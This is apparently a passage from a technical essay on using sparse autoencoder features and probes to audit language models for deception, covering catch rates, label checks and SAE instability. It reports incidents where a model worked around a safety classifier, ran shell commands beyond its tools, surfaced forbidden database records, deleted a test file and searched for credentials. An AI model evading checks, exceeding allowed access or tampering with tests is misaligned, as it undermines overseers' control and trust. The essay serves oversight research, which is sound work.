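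Wrong labels matter less when people read the transcripts that features flag. In another Mythos Preview transcript, the model decided that its tools couldn't complete a browser task, so it opened the application finder and ran shell commands from there. A "security bypass" feature helped surface the transcript, but the transcript shows those commands whether or not the feature's label is right.

Labels matter more when an audit uses them to describe what the model represents internally. In one case, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features related to evasion and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic compared them with the output of an activation verbalizer, a model that is trained to describe activations in words and can invent details. That output suggested that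 Mythos Preview regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

The usual test of label recall works badly for features that may respond to something the text doesn't mention. A judge who reads only the text will count a secrecy feature as wrong when it fires on text that doesn't mention secrecy. But the feature may have responded to something the model was concealing, and the judge can't distinguish this from a misfire. Telling them apart requires cases where someone knows from other evidence whether the model was hiding anything.

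A correct label also doesn't predict what the model will do next. When Anthropic strengthened an "unsafe and risky code" feature in a transcript where the model had searched for credentials, the model refused more often and searched less.

### When no deception feature fires

The Mythos Preview card interprets the absence of features differently in two transcripts. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search so broad that the answer to its task appeared in the results. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. In the other, the model deleted a test file. The activation verbalizer pointed to reasoning about a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspected that the SAE was too limited, and perhaps too small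 to have learned one.

The lack of feature activity in the database case is better evidence, because features for cheating fired strongly as soon as the answer appeared. This shows that the dictionary had relevant features that could fire in that setting. But those features may respond more readily to having the answer than to planning to get it.

When no feature on the auditor's list fires, that is evidence against deception only if the dictionary has a feature for the kind of deception at issue, the list includes that feature, and the feature fires when the deception occurs. Suppose the dictionary has the right feature for 60% of deceptive transcripts, the list includes that feature for 80% of those, and the feature fires on 70% of the transcripts that meet both conditions. The auditor would then catch $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 34%, of deceptive transcripts.

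Call this share the catch rate, $c$. If an auditor checks $N$ random transcripts, reads all the flagged ones and finds no deception, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of deceptive transcripts:

$$\text{share} < \frac{3}{cN}.$$

With 10,000 transcripts, the limit is about 1 in 1,100 at a catch rate $c$ of 34%, compared with 1 in 3,300 at a perfect catch rate. An auditor who has not measured the catch rate cannot report a limit, because $c$ could be close to zero.

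The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to run the whole list on transcripts known to contain deception. If at least one listed feature fires on 52 of 60, the catch rate is about 87%, with an interval of 76% to 93%. Using the lower end, the limit for 10,000 transcripts is about 1 in 2,500. The combined confidence is about 92% rather than 95%, because either estimate could be wrong. This test needs only 60 texts, while measuring a rare feature's label precision can take tens of thousands of silent excerpts. It also counts misses caused by features absent from the list, which a test of individual labels can't do.

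The result applies only to deception that resembles the known cases, which often come from models that researchers trained or instructed to deceive. It also depends on how the auditor combines activations across a transcript. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a follow-up to the hidden-objective exercise, reports 43 features that differ, after a Bonferroni correction, between a deceptive model's responses when it conceals something and its responses when it confesses. The difference disappears when the analysis pools whole conversations instead of the model's responses alone. A comparison with the model before its deceptive training suggests that some of the features reflect existing language patterns that the training amplified.

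The flagging threshold also limits the catch rate. If 5% of transcripts contain deception and a feature flags 1% of all transcripts, it can catch at most a fifth of the deceptive ones.

Developers use audits to argue that a problem is absent or unlikely, but they don't rely on features alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's alignment assessment would probably have revealed severe and pervasive misalignment. Such assessments also include tests of behavior, which can reveal problems that no feature represents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

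### Two hundred labels about deception

Auditors may also find features by searching the labels. Suppose a search of a million labels returns 200 that name deception, of which 20 are right. A test that passes 80% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones would pass 16 of the 20 right labels and 9 of the 180 wrong ones, so 36% of the labels that pass would be wrong.

The same test applied to a whole dictionary with 700,000 good labels would leave only 2.6% of the confirmed labels wrong. Both figures are correct, but the error rate for the dictionary is a poor estimate of the rate for the subset. Procedures that control the false discovery rate have the same limitation, because their guarantee covers the full list of confirmed labels, not a part that someone picks out later.

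Labels about deception could easily be worse than average, because an explainer may label any tense dialogue as deceptive. A search for such labels can also miss relevant features, such as one labeled "insincere praise".

An auditor can solve this by testing the subset as a separate group. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 labels, separating 90% recall from 80% takes about 270 activating examples per label. At the earlier price of $59 per million readings, testing all 200 labels costs about $3. The test would still pass 16 of the 20 right labels, and the chance of passing any wrong one would be at most 5%. Some of the 200 features will probably fire too rarely to supply 270 examples, and the auditor should list those as untestable.

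### Looking for a single wrong label

Financial auditors use discovery sampling when even one error would matter. They choose a sample large enough that it would probably include at least one error if errors were more common than some limit. The zero-failure rule from earlier gives the sample size for a large dictionary, counting labels instead of excerpts. Discovery sampling saves little work on a short list.

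| Labels in the group | Wrong labels | Random checks for a 95% chance of meeting a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 200 | 2 | 155 |
| 200 | 1 | 190 |

Even if all 299 checked labels are right, nearly 10,000 labels in a dictionary of a million could still be wrong. A random sample of 299 also has only about a 6% chance of including any of the 200 deception labels, so an auditor who relies on those labels should check all 200.

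The rule assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong label in the sample. If the checker misses one in five, the sample has to grow from 299 to 373 labels.

### The fate of "reasoning" features

Selecting features by contrast, as the Mythos Preview pipeline does, can pick out features that respond to words associated with a concept rather than to the concept itself. Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared text containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text and kept the 100 features whose activity differed most.

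They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this significantly increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, but those figures include small increases. In the combination with the fewest affected features, only 23 of 100 showed a large increase.

For 248 of the features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one detects and tried to write counterexamples, over up to ten rounds. A counterexample was either text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half its previous maximum, or a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many fired on openings such as "Let's break down" or on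 formal academic phrasing.

A label with 95% recall can still fail this search, because it has counterexamples and a capable model may find three of each kind in ten rounds. Running the same search on features with well-established labels would show how many good labels pass. The insertion test gives stronger evidence against a label, because adding "wait" to a passage about gardening doesn't turn it into reasoning. An auditor could test deception features the same way, by inserting the words that activate them most strongly into harmless transcripts.

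The study also doesn't rule out internal signs of reasoning in these models. Ma and colleagues note that the information could be spread across many features. An auditor watching a few features one at a time would then miss it, which is another reason to test the list on known cases.

### Why checks expire

A new SAE may not contain the features checked in the old one. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired features by encoder direction and again by decoder direction. They counted a feature as a strict match if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

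Increasing the number of tokens from 5 million to 50 million raised the share of features with strict matches from 2% to 29% for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 47% for another. The smaller SAEs often rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as the large one, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the same. If an auditor had confirmed 25 labels, about 7 to 12 of those features would have a strict match at the 50-million-token rates.

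Looser matches are not enough to justify copying a label from one feature to another. In one pair that both methods agreed on, the smaller SAE's label was about medical topics, while the larger SAE's was about mathematical expressions and code.

The comparison uses different amounts of training data, so two full-sized runs might agree more. But two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights could agree less. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. They also cite evidence that the unstable features lie in groups of directions that do recur, so the information may be preserved even when individual features don't recur.

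The model can change too. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot of Mythos Preview, analyzed several early versions of the model, and found that the effects of individual features on behavior often changed during later training. An auditor should repeat the checks whenever the model or the dictionary changes. Repeating them for 25 labels with 82 readings each costs about 12 cents. Repeating the test on known cases may cost much more, because people may have to find new examples of deception by the updated model.

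### Choosing the next check after seeing the last

Auditors rarely follow a fixed plan. If a label fails on two excerpts of dialogue, it is natural to check more dialogue next. Choosing samples this way would invalidate an ordinary p-value. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use e-values instead, so that the conclusions remain valid even when the auditor chooses what to sample next and when to stop along the way.

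The method could test the claim that a label's recall is at least 80% in every kind of text that supplies at least 5% of the feature's activating examples. The checker chooses a kind of text, draws a random activating example from it, and updates a score that starts at 1. A mismatch doubles the score and a match multiplies it by 0.75. If the claim is true, the score doesn't grow on average, whichever kinds of text the checker chooses. A score above 20 is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level, and six mismatches and three matches bring it to 27. Counterexamples that a model wrote on purpose don't count, because the checker must draw at random within each kind of text.

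Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues set up a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a fixed budget. Rejecting this hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit, and they prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the budget runs out. A pass shows the system has no serious weak spot only if the strategy would eventually have found any that existed.

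In the study's simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had weaknesses, while an auditor who already knew the weakness could expose it with 15 to 25 observations. The study also included a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and an adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones. A feature's label can likewise be accurate on average and still fail on some kinds of input.

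Like a test on hard negatives, an adaptive audit looks for difficult cases, so estimating average recall takes a separate random sample.

### Training a probe instead

An auditor who cares about one concept can train a linear probe instead of using the dictionary. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts whether the concept is present. The training examples define the concept, so there is no label to verify. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and SAE features detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals.

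The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in its training set, and 0.999 on prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks. The best single feature couldn't fit the training set well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although it still expected features to help with exploring unexplained behavior.

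Smith and colleagues report that other groups working at the same time mostly found something similar. Kantamneni and colleagues tested many datasets and found that classifiers built on SAE features rarely performed best. The exceptions were mainly cases where the training labels were badly corrupted or data was scarce. Apollo Research found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behavior. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when they took each feature's highest activation across the prompt.

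The best argument for keeping features is that they can reveal something nobody thought to train a probe for. In the DeepMind study, a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before training the final probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks too. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can also find such flaws in a dataset.

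For a claim about one known concept, a probe is usually the better choice because the auditor can measure its catch rate and false-alarm rate directly. If it flags all of 59 independent known cases, its catch rate is above 95% for cases of that kind. Rare concepts are still difficult. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, only 9% of the prompts it flags will be harmful.

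Probes also need examples with reliable answers. People can judge whether a prompt asks for something harmful, but they have more trouble telling whether a model is deceiving someone or suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic trained a probe on Mythos Preview to detect awareness of being evaluated, and found that its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the activation verbalizer's. Neither method has a known error rate for this task, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

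### What an audit should report

A reader can judge a conclusion based on features only if the audit reports how its authors chose and checked them. It should give:

- the versions of the model and the dictionary, and whether the authors repeated the label checks on both;
- how they found the features, how many candidates they considered, and how many were untestable;
- the firing threshold, and whether they pooled activations over whole conversations or only over the model's responses;
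- for each label that supports a claim, its recall on the audited kind of text, with the number of examples, an interval and the judge's error rates;
- the catch rate of the whole list on known cases, and where those cases came from;
- how many transcripts they audited, how many the features flagged, and how many of those people read;
- which samples they drew at random and which they chose after seeing earlier results.

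In the invented example above, the audit could conclude that the listed features caught 52 of 60 known cases of deception, and that people read every flagged transcript among 10,000 and found no deception. Deception of the kinds tested therefore probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 2,500 transcripts. Reporting only that "no deception features fired" would be less useful because it would leave out most of this.
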